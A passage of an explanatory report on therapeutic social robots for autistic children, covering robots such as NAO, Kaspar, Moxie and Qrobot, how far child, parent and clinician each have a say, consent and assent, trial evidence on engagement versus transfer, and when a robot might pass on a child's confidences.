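# How a therapeutic social robot for children should weigh child, parent and clinician

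## What is a therapeutic social robot, and whom does it serve?

A socially assistive robot helps people through social interaction, such as talk, gesture and play, rather than physical work. Therapists, teachers and parents use these robots with autistic children, mostly to practise social and communication skills such as copying a gesture, looking where someone is pointing and waiting for a turn. Researchers first tried the idea in the late 1990s with small mobile robots and soon moved on to humanoid ones. Clinics and laboratories remain the usual setting, though some schools have adopted them and at least one company has sold them to families.

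A therapeutic social robot serves a child, a parent and a clinician (the therapist, psychologist or other professional responsible for the child's treatment). The child plays with the robot, the parent has agreed to the sessions, and the clinician has usually decided what the sessions are for. They often want the same thing. When they don't, the robot will still either repeat an exercise or drop it, and either pass on what the child said or keep it private, so someone has to decide beforehand whose wishes it should follow.

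### Autism and behavioural training

Autism (formally, autism spectrum disorder) brings difficulties with social interaction and communication, along with narrow interests and repetitive behaviour. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes a spectrum that ranges from children who have mild trouble starting or continuing a conversation to children who communicate very little, in words or otherwise, and show no interest in their peers. A nine-year-old who can argue with a robot and a four-year-old who has never spoken may share a diagnosis, so a rule that suits one can be useless for the other.

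Many of the exercises that robots run come from Applied Behaviour Analysis (ABA). ABA is a family of techniques rather than a single therapy, according to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025), a review of autism care for US military families. The techniques are based on the science of learning, and practitioners use them singly or in combination. They include prompting, which means helping the child towards the right response, and reinforcement, which means following that response with something the child likes so that the child gives it more often. In discrete trial training, a highly structured form of ABA, the adult gives an instruction and waits. The adult rewards the child for following the instruction, and otherwise demonstrates or prompts. Psychologists began using behavioural methods with young autistic children in the 1960s, and Ivar Lovaas's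 programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, later built them into a comprehensive treatment.

Billing and colleagues judge that ABA has more consistent evidence behind it than other treatments for autism. A review commissioned by the National Academies examined six meta-analyses, covering 73 studies and 2,241 children under nine. It found mostly moderate to large gains in IQ and everyday practical skills, and smaller, more mixed gains in communication. But the programmes in that review averaged ten or more hours a week and lasted at least six months. A robot that runs discrete trials for a handful of short sessions uses the format of ABA but provides much less treatment, so it needs to be tested separately.

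Autistic adults have objected that the traditional form of discrete trial training rewards compliance, suppresses behaviour characteristic of autistic people and treats autism as something to cure, and they fear that it does harm. The National Academies describe the evidence of harm as anecdotal but take the ethical concern seriously. They also note that many neurodiversity advocates, who regard autism as a human difference and not a defect, support respectful programmes that build skills. Newer, "naturalistic" kinds of ABA follow the child's own interests and choices during ordinary activities, which probably makes them harder to program. A discrete trial, with its fixed instruction, short list of correct answers and reward, is already close to a computer program, which may be why robots so often use the strand of ABA that its critics like least.

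### Three robots

*Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a review, describes NAO, a small humanoid robot, as the best known and most used in this field. In DREAM, a European research project, therapists at three sites in Romania worked with 61 autistic children aged three to six between March 2017 and August 2018. Thirty had NAO as their partner, and the other 31 had a human partner.

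In the procedure Billing and colleagues describe, the child sat at a table facing NAO, with a therapist at the side. To practise joint attention (looking at the same thing as someone else), NAO looked at a picture on a touch screen, pointed at it and said "look". If the child looked too, NAO gave praise, and if not, it invited another try. After three failed attempts, the therapist stepped in with a prompt. At the next level of difficulty NAO pointed without speaking, and at the hardest it only looked. Cameras around the table tracked the child's gaze, posture and face, and software used those readings to judge whether the child had succeeded. A second therapist, sitting behind the child, monitored these judgements and corrected the robot's response when the software was wrong. Each exercise followed a written script, which formed part of the protocol, clinicians' term for the written plan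 of exercises, prompts, rewards and goals for the sessions.

Kaspar looks more like a child. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire built the first one in 2005, and recent models stand about 56 centimetres tall, with eyes, a nose and a mouth but little other facial detail. *Developing Kaspar* (Wood, Zaraki and colleagues, 2019) describes how requests from teachers and lessons from earlier sessions shaped each version. Sensors in the hands, feet, chest and face register touch, and the body can turn away when a child hits it, which gives the adult a chance to talk about acceptable touch. Magnets in the hands let it hold a spoon or a toothbrush, and nursery staff have used pretend meals with Kaspar to encourage some autistic children to eat. In other games, children move toys in and out of the robot's line of sight to learn that someone else may not see what they see. The University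 of Hertfordshire's *Meet Kaspar* presents the robot as a "social mediator", meant to help the child get on with adults and other children, so getting on better with Kaspar alone is not enough.

Moxie was a consumer robot for children of about six to nine to use at home. Embodied, the company that sold it, has since shut down. At the launch, Ackerman reported in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that the company hoped a child would start with 15 to 20 minutes a day. Each week had a theme, such as friendship or respect, and the child helped Moxie with "missions" that included drawing, reading together and breathing exercises. The skills it was meant to teach included eye contact and turn taking. Embodied had talked early on to families with autistic children, who said they would want the same robot for their other children, so the company aimed Moxie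 at children in general. Experience with Moxie is therefore not necessarily experience with autistic children.

One reason to use a robot is that it is predictable. A person who says "well done" ten times varies their tone and expression slightly each time, and some autistic children find that variation tiring or confusing. A robot can repeat the same phrase and gesture exactly. Its face also carries fewer signals at once, which was part of Kaspar's appeal from the start. Wood and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a mime artist performed the same robotic movements for autistic children, sometimes in plain clothes and sometimes in silver costume and make-up. The artist's appearance substantially affected how much the children wanted to interact. A robot also doesn't get tired or impatient over many repeated trials.

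These are all reasons to try a robot, but trials have to test whether they are true. If a robot is easier for a child because it is unlike a person, practice with it may not prepare the child for people. The robot's patience can also be a drawback. A tired therapist eventually gives up on an exercise the child can't stand, but a robot continues until its program or someone in the room stops it.

### Who is in charge of the robot

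In a Wizard of Oz set-up, a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself. *Extending Robot Therapy for Children with Autism Using Mobile and Web Application* describes one such arrangement with 20 autistic children, aged about two to six, in Macedonia and Croatia, where a paediatrician used a remote keyboard to choose the robot Kaspar's movements and recorded phrases. The operator controls each gesture, so when the operator is also the clinician, as in that study, the robot more or less carries out the clinician's decisions. In other studies a technician works the controls, which *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA* identifies as a problem because the therapist, not the operator, is supposed to lead the session.

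In most robot therapy for autistic children and others with developmental conditions, an adult still chooses the robot's moves, according to *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (Li, Schijve and colleagues, 2025). This is expensive and slow, and the adult is not fully watching the child while choosing the robot's next move.

Supervised autonomy is the compromise, in which the robot chooses its actions within goals set by a clinician, who can override it. DREAM worked this way, with the supervising therapist behind the child. The latest Kaspar gives the operator more control. Its software proposes the next behaviour on a screen, and the robot performs it only once the operator approves. Wood and colleagues tried that system with four autistic children at a school, over 11 sessions. The decision software worked, but poor lighting and similar problems disrupted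 the object recognition, and the researcher had to override it. So the clinician, teacher or parent stays in charge, provided they pay attention and know enough to recognise when the robot's choice is wrong.

When a robot is fully autonomous, nobody approves or corrects its actions as they happen. An early Kaspar ran a collaborative game this way, with motion controllers strapped to the children's arms. The children's teamwork improved, but no one could adjust the game on the spot, which shut out autistic children with higher support needs. Wood's group therefore went back to keeping an adult in the loop. They also give an ethical reason for doing so, which is that a robot that misreads a child may upset the child or reward the wrong behaviour. Moxie, by contrast, ran on its own in the family's home and sent progress reports to the parent's phone. In such a case, whoever wrote the software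 and chose its settings has authority without being in the room.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, make it harder for clinicians to check in advance what a robot will say. Li and colleagues put a small one into MiRo-E, a robot that looks like a small animal, and tested it with two parent-child pairs as they built a LEGO model under time pressure. Both children were ten-year-old girls, one autistic and the other with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Researchers watched for signs of stress and triggered the robot when they judged that it should step in, and the language model then generated what it said. The team classes this as supervised autonomy, which is a fair description of the timing but not of the words. A clinician can read a script in advance and strike out a sentence, but with a language model they can read only standing instructions, such as this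 one from Li's team: "Keep your answers short, and always end with an action point." The robot also loses some of the predictability that made robots attractive in the first place.

### The three principals, and the company

In law and economics, a "principal" is someone on whose behalf another acts. A therapeutic robot's principals are the people whose instructions or interests it is meant to serve, namely the child, the parent and the clinician.

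The child is both patient and user, and is the only one of the three who knows what the exercise feels like. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, a study of social robots and informed consent, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) warn that a child may tell a robot secrets they would keep from an adult, without understanding that it may record them or reveal them to other people. They think an autistic child is unlikely to recognize the technical capabilities behind a NAO robot's friendly appearance. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it will be wrong about some autistic children because they differ so much. Still, a designer can't assume that a child knows who might hear what they tell the robot.

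The parent has legal authority and knows the child's daily life. *Pediatric decision making*, part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics for US doctors, describes parents as "best positioned to understand their child's unique needs and interests." A mother knows, for example, that her son slept badly or that Tuesday's session follows a swimming lesson he dreads. At home, she also switches the robot on.

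The clinician knows which treatments tend to work and can tell whether a child is having a bad week or the treatment plan is wrong. Consensus guidance by paediatric ethicists, summarised in the trade magazine MLO's *SLU ethicists, leading scholars publish guidance for parents, physicians making medical decisions*, gives clinicians the primary responsibility to protect and promote the child's health interests, even though parents are the ones who agree to the treatment. The guidance also assumes that clinicians will meet their legal duties to report to the state. A robot has no professional licence, so someone who has one must be responsible for it.

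The manufacturer also has a stake in the robot. Moxie cost $1,500 with a year of content included, and $60 a month after that, so Embodied earned more if children kept wanting to play. The company's co-founder, Paolo Pirjanian, told Ackerman that Moxie's system of rewards drew on child therapy and the video-game industry, but that Embodied did not want to make addictive games. The company also made choices that a professional would make in a clinic. If a child said "I don't want to talk about it", Moxie would gently insist, then move on and return to the subject later if it was important. If a child talked about something risky, such as bullying, the parent got an alert.

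Berzuk and colleagues point out that parents have little power to negotiate over such choices. Parents must accept the contract as written or go without the robot, and a parent who sees it as a necessity for an autistic child may feel unable to refuse. Berzuk and colleagues compare the company to a bar, which owes its customers a legal duty of care because it profits from selling them something that lowers their guard. The comparison seems apt. A company's interests are legitimate, but it is not a principal, because no family takes on a therapy robot to serve its maker. Its commercial interest still matters because it can quietly change how the robot treats its principals.

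### Best interests, consent and the child's say

An adult deciding for another adult can often ask what that person would have chosen. For a young child, this question may have no answer because, according to the AMA's *CEJA Rep. 3-I-18* (2018), young children are unlikely to have formed settled views and preferences. Law and medical ethics therefore rely on the best interests standard, which requires adults to decide according to what is good for the child. Article 3 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in the actions of courts, public authorities and welfare institutions. This wording leaves room for other considerations; for adoption, the Convention uses the stronger phrase "the paramount consideration". Article 18 makes the child's best interests the "basic concern" of parents. These provisions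 do not settle what should happen when a parent and a clinician sincerely disagree about what is good for a child.

Parental consent is a parent's legal permission for a child's treatment. Doctors often prefer the word "permission" because, strictly speaking, people consent only for themselves. The American Academy of Pediatrics technical report *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016) pairs "parental permission" with the child's assent. Permission is meant to be a continuing process, so a signature on the first day does not cover everything that follows.

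Assent is the child's agreement, and dissent is the child's refusal. Neither has the legal force of a parent's consent, but both carry moral weight, which increases as the child matures. Under the AMA code, the duty to seek assent is stronger the more mature the child is and the more clearly they can express a preference. Doctors and parents should try to find out why a child refuses, and should respect the refusal unless immediate treatment is essential to save the child's life or prevent serious, irreversible harm.

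Assent rests on the idea of evolving capacities, which is that a child's say over his or her own life grows with understanding. The phrase comes from Article 5 of the Convention, which asks states to respect parents' guidance as long as it fits the child's developing abilities. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the UN body that monitors the treaty, explained in its *Statement on article 5* (2023) that parents should gradually move from direction to "reminders and advice and later to an exchange on an equal footing". This change happens at no fixed age. The committee also warned adults against using a child's relative immaturity as an excuse for authoritarian control.

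Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child capable of forming a view the right to be heard, and it sets no minimum age. This is important for autistic children, because a child may reason much better than his classmates but have far more trouble saying what he wants. Article 2 also forbids discrimination on grounds of disability, so a diagnosis alone is no reason to give a child's refusal less weight.

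### An invented case

In an invented case, a nine-year-old autistic boy has a socially assistive robot at home. His clinician's protocol calls for ten eye-contact exercises in every session, and the robot runs them without the clinician in the room. His mother has asked to know everything he says to the robot. One day the boy tells it that he hates the exercises and asks it not to tell his mother.

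In a variant of the case, the boy says that an adult at home hits him. The rest is unchanged, including his mother's request to know everything he says.

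## What have trials with autistic children found?

Whether the boy in the invented case should have to do ten eye-contact exercises depends partly on how much they are likely to help him. If practice with a robot reliably gave autistic children skills they went on to use with people, a clinician would have some reason to coax a reluctant child, and a doubtful parent would have some reason to agree. If the benefit is small or uncertain, the child's reluctance and the parent's doubts should count for more.

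Most of the evidence comes from small studies. Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues (2022), in *The use of social robots with children and young people*, found 40 studies up to April 2021, with an average of ten autistic children each. Seventeen were randomised trials, in which children are randomly assigned to get the robot or not. Several larger trials have appeared since, and their results don't all agree.

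### The DREAM trials

Two of the more rigorous trials came from DREAM, the European project that used NAO. Daniel David of Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania and colleagues published both in the journal *Science Robotics* on 24 December 2025, as HealthDay (2026) reported.

The clinic trial tested efficacy, or whether a treatment can work under controlled conditions. Sixty-nine autistic children with a mean age of 4.4 attended 12 sessions, two a week. One group practised with a robot under a therapist's supervision, and the other had conventional treatment from a person. MedPath's *DREAM Project Trial*, a copy of the trial's public registration, describes the conventional treatment as therapy derived from ABA. The robot was meant to deliver the same treatment, so the trial compared two play partners more than two kinds of therapy. Both groups worked on imitation, joint attention and turn-taking,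 and their results were equivalent. The robot group was more engaged, which The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) describes as smiling and making eye contact more.

The other trial tested effectiveness, meaning how well a treatment works in more ordinary conditions. The 63 autistic children in it had a mean age of 5.9 years and received only five sessions. The robot group used a simpler, portable set-up suitable for a school or a home. The results were again equivalent to those of standard treatment, and the children imitated a robot better than they imitated a person. Byford notes in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that a human therapist supervised the robot-assisted therapy, so these trials don't show what happens when a family runs the robot alone.

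### Equal to what?

In an equivalence trial, researchers decide in advance how big a difference between two treatments would matter, then check whether the actual difference is smaller than that. If it is, the treatments did about equally well. Both may have worked, or neither may have done much and the children improved for other reasons. Four-year-olds tend to get better at taking turns as they grow, and some of that can happen in six weeks. Only an untreated group could show how much of the improvement would have happened without treatment. According to The Star, David's team acknowledged that they had no such group and said they would like one in a future study.

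The evidence for ABA comes from programmes of ten or more hours a week. It doesn't show that a much smaller amount of ABA works, so a therapy that does as well as that smaller amount may not work either. The registered plan for the DREAM trial was eight sessions of about 45 minutes. The published trial had 12, which at the same length comes to nine hours in total, less than one week of such a programme.

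This equivalence is still useful to know. On these results, a parent choosing between a session with NAO and the same session with a person has no reason to expect the child to learn less from NAO. If a child dislikes the robot and would rather practise with a person, switching would sacrifice no benefit that the trial could detect. A clinician who wants the child to learn turn-taking may therefore have grounds to keep practising it, but hardly any to insist on the robot.

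*Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, a 2026 review, ranks robot-assisted therapy as the best supported of the AI-enabled treatments for autism, but stresses that David's team showed equivalence, not superiority. The team see the robot as a way to reduce therapists' workload. The clinic version has not yet done so, because each robot session needed two therapists.

### Better than a therapist?

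A few trials have reported that children do better with a robot than without one. *Effectiveness of robotic intervention on improving social development and participation of children* (Chung, Sin and Chow, 2025) included the kind of control group that DREAM lacked. Autistic children who trained with a robot improved more in communication and back-and-forth social interaction than the control group. They also improved more than children who had a comparable programme from a human therapist, according to *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025).

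In *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children*, Di Cara, La Fauci and colleagues (2025) studied 37 autistic children in Sicily, aged 4 to 12. "Minimally verbal" usually means that a child uses fewer than 20 intelligible words or phrases. All the children had 12 weekly sessions of speech therapy. The robot NAO assisted the therapist with 19 of the children, and the other 18 had therapy without it. Assessors who didn't know which therapy a child had received tested the child's language before and after. Averaged over the language measures, about two and a half times as many children improved in the NAO group as in the other group.

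That is an impressive difference, and the blind assessment makes it more credible than a parent's rating would be. But the analysis counted how many children improved and ignored how much they improved. Its main significance test also used the language measures as its data points, rather than the children. Several of those measures overlap because some are totals of others, so the result looks more certain than a trial of 37 children can justify. The children in the NAO group also made more requests over the weeks, rising from about 7 a session to about 17. Nobody counted requests in the other group, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the robot.

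Pooling trials in a meta-analysis should help with small samples. Kouroupa and colleagues pooled seven randomised trials and found a modest benefit for autistic children's social functioning (effect size 0.35, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.61). They concluded that the findings supported the use of robots. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reached a less favourable conclusion. Their review also covers robots for older adults, but all five trials they pooled on social and communication skills involved autistic children, 151 in total. The pooled effect was 0.45, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.52 to 1.42).

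The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.45 would mean that the average child in the robot group does better than about two-thirds of the comparison group, which would be a worthwhile benefit. The interval gives the range of average effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. At the bottom of the range, children do noticeably worse with robots than with the alternative, and at the top they do enormously better. Zero is well inside the range, so the five trials don't establish whether robots help.

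Kim and Jeon's larger average effect supports a weaker conclusion because the results of their five trials differed widely and their statistical method makes more allowance for having so few. They also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect would probably fall in a new setting. It runs from −1.66 to 2.56, so a clinic that bought a robot because of this average would have very little idea what to expect.

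The pooled studies also use different comparisons. In a trial by Yun and colleagues, for example, autistic children's eye contact improved about as much with a robot as with a therapist. Such a result pulls the average towards zero, although a robot that matched a good therapist would be doing well. The review's studies date from 2015 to 2024 and don't include the DREAM trials, which would probably lower the average further for the same reason.

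Kim and Jeon rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because all five trials involved autistic children and humanoid robots. That is a limitation for their review, which also covers dementia care, but not for a question about autistic children. Their other reasons still apply here, since the samples were small and families could not be kept from knowing whether their child's partner was a robot. *Pediatric social robotics in ASD*, a paper from September 2026, similarly criticizes the field as a whole, describing the robots as mainly engaging or entertaining children, without validation as treatments in their own right.

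Kouroupa and colleagues found greater benefits in younger children. The DREAM children were mostly much younger than the nine-year-old boy in the invented case, and they had a therapist in the room. He does eye-contact exercises at home without his clinician and says he hates them, and these trials provide very little evidence to weigh against his objection.

### Engagement and transfer

Engagement is how much a child attends to the robot and takes part in the session. Transfer means that the child uses a skill with other people after practising it with the robot. Families put up with therapy to achieve transfer, but engagement is easier to measure because it happens during the session, in front of a camera.

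The main measures in the DREAM registration fall somewhere in between. Clinicians were to rate how well each child imitated, shared attention and took turns with the "play partner", whether that was a robot or a person. A child in the robot group could therefore score better just by getting better at copying NAO. The portable trial suggests this is a real concern, because the children there copied a robot more successfully than a person. That result is a good reason to start practice with a robot and to check what happens afterwards.

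Engagement can also fall while a skill improves. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, a 2025 review, mentions a study in which autistic children got better at joint attention but gradually paid less attention to the robot NAO. The novelty may have worn off, or the children may have started to look at what NAO was pointing at. In either case, holding the children's gaze would have been the wrong goal for the robot's designer.

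Early evidence of transfer came from a home study that Brian Scassellati and colleagues published in 2018. *Intelligent robots could prove to be a boon for autism therapies* (Picard and Rudovic, 2018) describes it. Twelve families with autistic children received a tablet with social games and a commercial robot called Jibo. The children had a 30-minute session every day for more than a month, during which Jibo made suggestions and modelled good social behaviour. The children became better at using gestures and gaze to share attention with their caregivers, and they used these skills when Jibo wasn't there. Twelve families are too few to show whether such skills reliably transfer. Still, parents could play the games with their children, so a child might be practising with a person from the first day, which may have helped the skills carry over.

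A Dutch trial with a robot dog had a more disappointing result. Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025), in *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted*, studied 65 children aged 7 to 16, 31 autistic and 34 with Down syndrome. Twenty-four children had five weekly sessions with a therapist and a real dog, 21 had the same programme with a toy robot dog, and 20 had no treatment. The activities included recognising emotions and leading the dog round an obstacle course the children had built. Parents then rated their children's everyday behaviour, which comes closer to measuring transfer than rating their play with the dog would.

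Children who worked with a real dog improved more in emotional attunement, such as comforting someone who is sad, and in controlling their emotions. Children who worked with the robot dog showed no clear gain over those who had no treatment. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a 2026 review, cites this as a warning that a new and engaging technology is not necessarily better.

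The trial doesn't support much more than that. Van Der Steen and colleagues analysed the autistic children together with those who had Down syndrome, and only 11 autistic children worked with the robot. They also recruited the robot group separately and later, so children were not randomly assigned to the robot. One researcher ran all the robot sessions at a university, while various therapists worked with their own dogs near the families' homes. Some of the difference may come from who ran the sessions or where they took place.

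### Taking the robot away

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, studied the question by taking a robot away from children who already had one. The robot, Qrobot, is a penguin-shaped desktop device sold in China. It responds to spoken commands, tells stories and runs quizzes, including some in which the child names the feelings of characters in pictures. They recruited 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had been using Qrobot for at most three months.

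After a first round of tests, the researchers randomly assigned 20 families to keep the robot and 20 to store it out of the child's sight and reach for eight weeks. Families who kept Qrobot used it as usual, without a programme set by a therapist, and most used it daily or almost daily. At the start, after four weeks and at the end, the child's guardian filled in questionnaires about the child's anxiety, social motivation (the drive to seek out and enjoy company) and empathy. The children rated their own anxiety and mood, and took a test of judging people's feelings from pictures of their eyes. The final analysis covered 37 children, 19 with the robot and 18 without.

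| Average score | Kept the robot, start and end | Robot removed, start and end | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by guardian | 37.8, then 32.6 | 40.4, then 40.2 | Lower |
| Anxiety and depression, rated by child | 64.0, then 40.2 | 69.2, then 68.8 | Lower |
| Social motivation, rated by guardian | 35.1, then 30.2 | 32.8, then 41.2 | Higher |
| Empathy, rated by guardian | 37.4, then 34.9 | 34.8, then 40.6 | Higher |
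| Reading emotions from eyes, child's test | 13.8, then 13.3 | 13.8, then 16.6 | Higher |

The children who kept Qrobot became less anxious, but their social scores stayed flat or fell. Social scores rose among the children who lost it, whose anxiety changed little. The children who kept the robot rated it 98 out of 100 for ease of use, so poor usability can't explain the difference.

The guardians' accounts fit the scores. One boy who had kept his robot took it into a corner when guests came and didn't greet them. Another could answer its questions about emotions correctly but often seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried. In a family that had put the robot away, a girl fetched her blanket, covered her mother with it and told her to rest.

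There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects. Guardians supplied most of the ratings, and they knew whether the robot had been taken away. A mother who has just locked away a favourite toy for an experiment may well look harder for signs that it helped. The final gap in social motivation was 1.75 standard deviations, almost four times the pooled benefit of robot therapy in Kim and Jeon's review, and it is hard to believe that removing the robot does that much.

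The eye test results also favoured removal, and they are less open to this objection because researchers scored the children's own answers. The children took the same test three times and could have improved with practice, but both groups had the same practice. However, matching feelings to pictures of eyes differs considerably from comforting a sister.

The groups also differed at the start. The children who lost the robot had a longer recorded history of autism, 20.8 months on average against 15.2, so they may have already had more help and been more ready to turn to people. The pattern was much the same after adjusting for this and for age. About a third of the final gap in anxiety scores (32.6 against 40.2) was already there at the start, so comparing only the final scores makes the robot look somewhat more calming than it was.

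Another difficulty is that removing the robot also changed how the children spent their time. Eleven of the 18 guardians in that group described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outside, and nine described more time with a tablet or television. Extra attention from parents might explain much of the social improvement, in which case a family could perhaps get the same result by playing together more and keeping the robot. Meng and colleagues had no usage logs, so they can't say how long the other children spent with Qrobot, what they did with it or whether a parent joined in.

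The trial is therefore better evidence that a child can be thoroughly engaged with a robot without this carrying over to people than that robots make autistic children less sociable. It also compares keeping a robot with losing one, and neither describes a family that has never owned one.

### The child's comfort and the social goals

If the pattern is real, the same robot helped with one goal and hindered another. Meng and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call the "comfort trap". A robot is predictable and always available, and it requires little in return. These qualities calm a child, but they may also remove the need to practise with people, who are harder to predict. The team presents this as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

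Anxiety is common among autistic children, so the calming effect is a benefit in its own right, as Meng's team emphasise. One guardian reported that a boy who used to cry and scream for over half an hour when upset could now calm down in about 20 minutes. That change may matter more to his family than a gain of several points on a social motivation scale.

There is no neutral way to add the two effects together. A child may like the robot's company. A parent who has to get everyone through the evening may value the calm, while a clinician whose protocol is about social skills may want the robot to play a smaller part. They could all accept the same trial results and still disagree about what the robot should do next. The figures show what might be lost with each choice, but someone still has to decide whether it is better for the child to be calmer or more sociable.

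The choice may not always be so stark. Meng and colleagues propose that a robot end each activity by sending the child to a person, for instance to ask how someone is feeling. It could also start a breathing exercise and then hand over to a parent, or its sessions could get shorter over time. Their trial didn't test these ideas because they couldn't modify Qrobot. The Jibo study is somewhat encouraging, but it measured different things in a different kind of programme.

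The trial also offers some reassurance to parents who want to try taking the robot away for a while. Guardians watched for lasting distress and described an initial adjustment followed by stability. One child asked where the robot was a few times and adapted after about a week. Average anxiety didn't rise in the group that went without the robot. Most of these children therefore tolerated temporary removal, which can also test transfer, though they had owned the robot for at most three months when the trial began.

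In December 2025 the Luxembourg Institute of Health (2025) announced a study of QTrobot, in which 69 families with young autistic children would use a robot-led programme at home. The study was due to finish by the end of 2026. LuxAI, which makes the robot, is one of the partners.

### Refusals, conflicts and what parents heard

These trials provide little information about how often autistic children refuse an exercise. The DREAM registration lists skills, task performance, engagement and speech as outcomes. An engagement rating might drop when a child refuses, but it can't distinguish a child who is bored from one who wants to stop. In Kouroupa and colleagues' table of randomised trials, the usual entry for adverse events is "not reported". One exception is an American trial with very young autistic children, in which three left at the first session because of distress, one from the robot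 group and two from the waiting list.

Di Cara and colleagues had therapists record any sign of discomfort or fear. The therapists saw none, and every child completed all 12 sessions. But the study admitted only children who attended therapy consistently, and excluded those with severe behaviour problems such as persistent aggression or self-injury. Meng and colleagues had a similar exclusion. There are sound safety reasons for such rules, but a child who can't say "no" in words may say it by hitting or running away, so the rules probably kept out some of the children most likely to refuse.

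Van den Berk-Smeekens, van Dongen-Boomsma and colleagues (2020) come closer to the question in *Adherence and acceptability of a robot-assisted Pivotal Response treatment protocol for children*, which drew on both autistic children and their parents to judge whether a robot-assisted programme was acceptable. But a child may find the programme as a whole acceptable and still refuse it on a particular afternoon, or like the robot and hate one of its exercises.

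Researchers can count how many children refuse contact with a robot. Van Der Steen and colleagues cite a study of children aged three to six, not specifically autistic, in which 30.5 per cent refused contact with a robot dog and 18.2 per cent with a real one. Those figures can't be applied to autistic children, but clinicians could learn from the same count in a therapy trial how many children refused the robot, which average skill scores don't show.

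Trials also tend to leave out families in open disagreement. A parent who objects to the treatment doesn't sign the consent form, and a family that starts to argue about the treatment can withdraw. The researchers or therapists usually set the programme before the first session. As a result, average scores can't show what happens when a mother wants the exercises to continue, her son wants to stop and the clinician would prefer different ones.

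These trials also didn't examine what a robot should pass on to parents. It isn't among David's registered outcomes or the measures that Meng's and Di Cara's teams used. In Meng's trial, most of the information came from guardians reporting on their children. Nobody measured what the children told Qrobot, whether any of it reached their parents or whether the children would have minded.

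## When should the robot tell an adult what a child has said?

The boy in the invented case tells his robot that he hates the eye-contact exercises and asks it not to tell his mother. If the robot, or the system behind it, tells an adult what he confided, that is a disclosure. His mother has asked for such disclosures, so the robot can't satisfy both of them.

How often a robot will face this conflict depends on whether children confide in robots in the first place.

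### Do children confide in robots?

In a preliminary experiment, the lead researcher told children aged four to six a secret and asked them to keep it. Each child played follow-the-leader with an adult and with a humanoid robot, and during a break they were asked up to five questions that prompted them to reveal the secret. They told the robot about as readily as the adult, after a similar amount of prompting. The researchers were exploring whether robots might one day gather sensitive information from children who may have been maltreated, and this result suggests that a robot would do about as well as an adult. But the secret was the researcher's, not the child's, so revealing it was probably much easier than admitting to something painful.

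Older children are more likely to expect discretion from a robot than from a person. In *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy*, Henkel, Baugus and colleagues (2019) analysed 142 interviews with children aged 8 to 17 in Mississippi about bullying at school. They randomly assigned each child to a human interviewer or a humanoid robot. Two researchers hidden in another room chose what the interviewer said, and the human interviewers read their lines from a concealed teleprompter. Afterwards, a researcher asked each child open questions about the interviewer, such as whether the child could tell the interviewer things they couldn't tell other people.

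Nineteen per cent of the children who had talked to a robot said it would protect their privacy, compared with 7 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Eleven per cent said the robot wouldn't judge them, compared with 3 per cent for the human interviewers. Nobody asked the children directly whether the interviewer would keep a secret, so these figures count only children who brought it up themselves. Fifty-five per cent said they could tell the robot things they couldn't tell other people, compared with 38 per cent for the human interviewers, but chance could explain that difference.

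Several children reasoned that the robot would gain nothing by telling. That is a sensible way to predict whether a classmate will gossip, but a robot passes on information because somebody has set it up to do so. A researcher had even told the children, in front of their parents, that the study would record what they said and did. One warier child did not know where the information would go and reported, "I had to stop myself because it's a robot." Berzuk and colleagues worry that autistic children may not see what lies behind a robot's friendly appearance, and this concern seems to apply to many other children too.

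A child who trusts a robot to keep a secret won't necessarily tell it more. Henkel's team designed the interviews mainly to find out whether children would reveal more to a robot, but the 2019 article covers only the follow-up questions, so it doesn't show whether they did. Sixty-three per cent of the children said the robot had understood how they felt, compared with 85 per cent for the human interviewers. A child could therefore see little point in telling a robot a secret, even if they believed the robot would keep it.

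A promise of confidentiality seems to affect how much people use a robot. In a series of experiments with 2,012 participants, students used robot teachers more when the robots kept their interactions confidential, partly because the students worried about how others would judge them. It is reasonable to expect the same worry to affect whether a child tells a robot about trouble at home, although that is very different from asking a robot teacher for help.

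Teenagers already confide serious things in chatbots, which have no body or face. In early 2026, researchers surveyed about 1,900 Australians aged 16 to 18 about online sexual victimisation, including fake sexual images made with AI. According to InDaily's *Child abuse reported to AI chat bots before SA parents* (2026), 18.7 per cent said they had told an AI about their experience, and 13.2 per cent had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. These teenagers are much older than most children in robot therapy, and they could turn to a chatbot at any hour. Still, designers can no longer assume that people will confide serious things in a machine too rarely to plan for it.

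None of these studies was designed to test autistic children. Some autistic children might confide more in a robot because they find it easier to talk to than a person, and others might never think of it as someone to tell. Until somebody measures this, a clinic has to be ready for both.

### What families and experts want

In *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) found that children wanted less privacy from the robot, and parents wanted less information, than one might expect. They held workshops at a science museum in the United States and analysed the answers of six families with children aged 7 to 11. The families met Haru, a small tabletop robot, and read stories about it in a kitchen, a dining room and a child's bedroom. For each thing Haru might notice, remember or pass on, the child and the parent first answered separately whether it was okay, and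 then had to agree on an answer.

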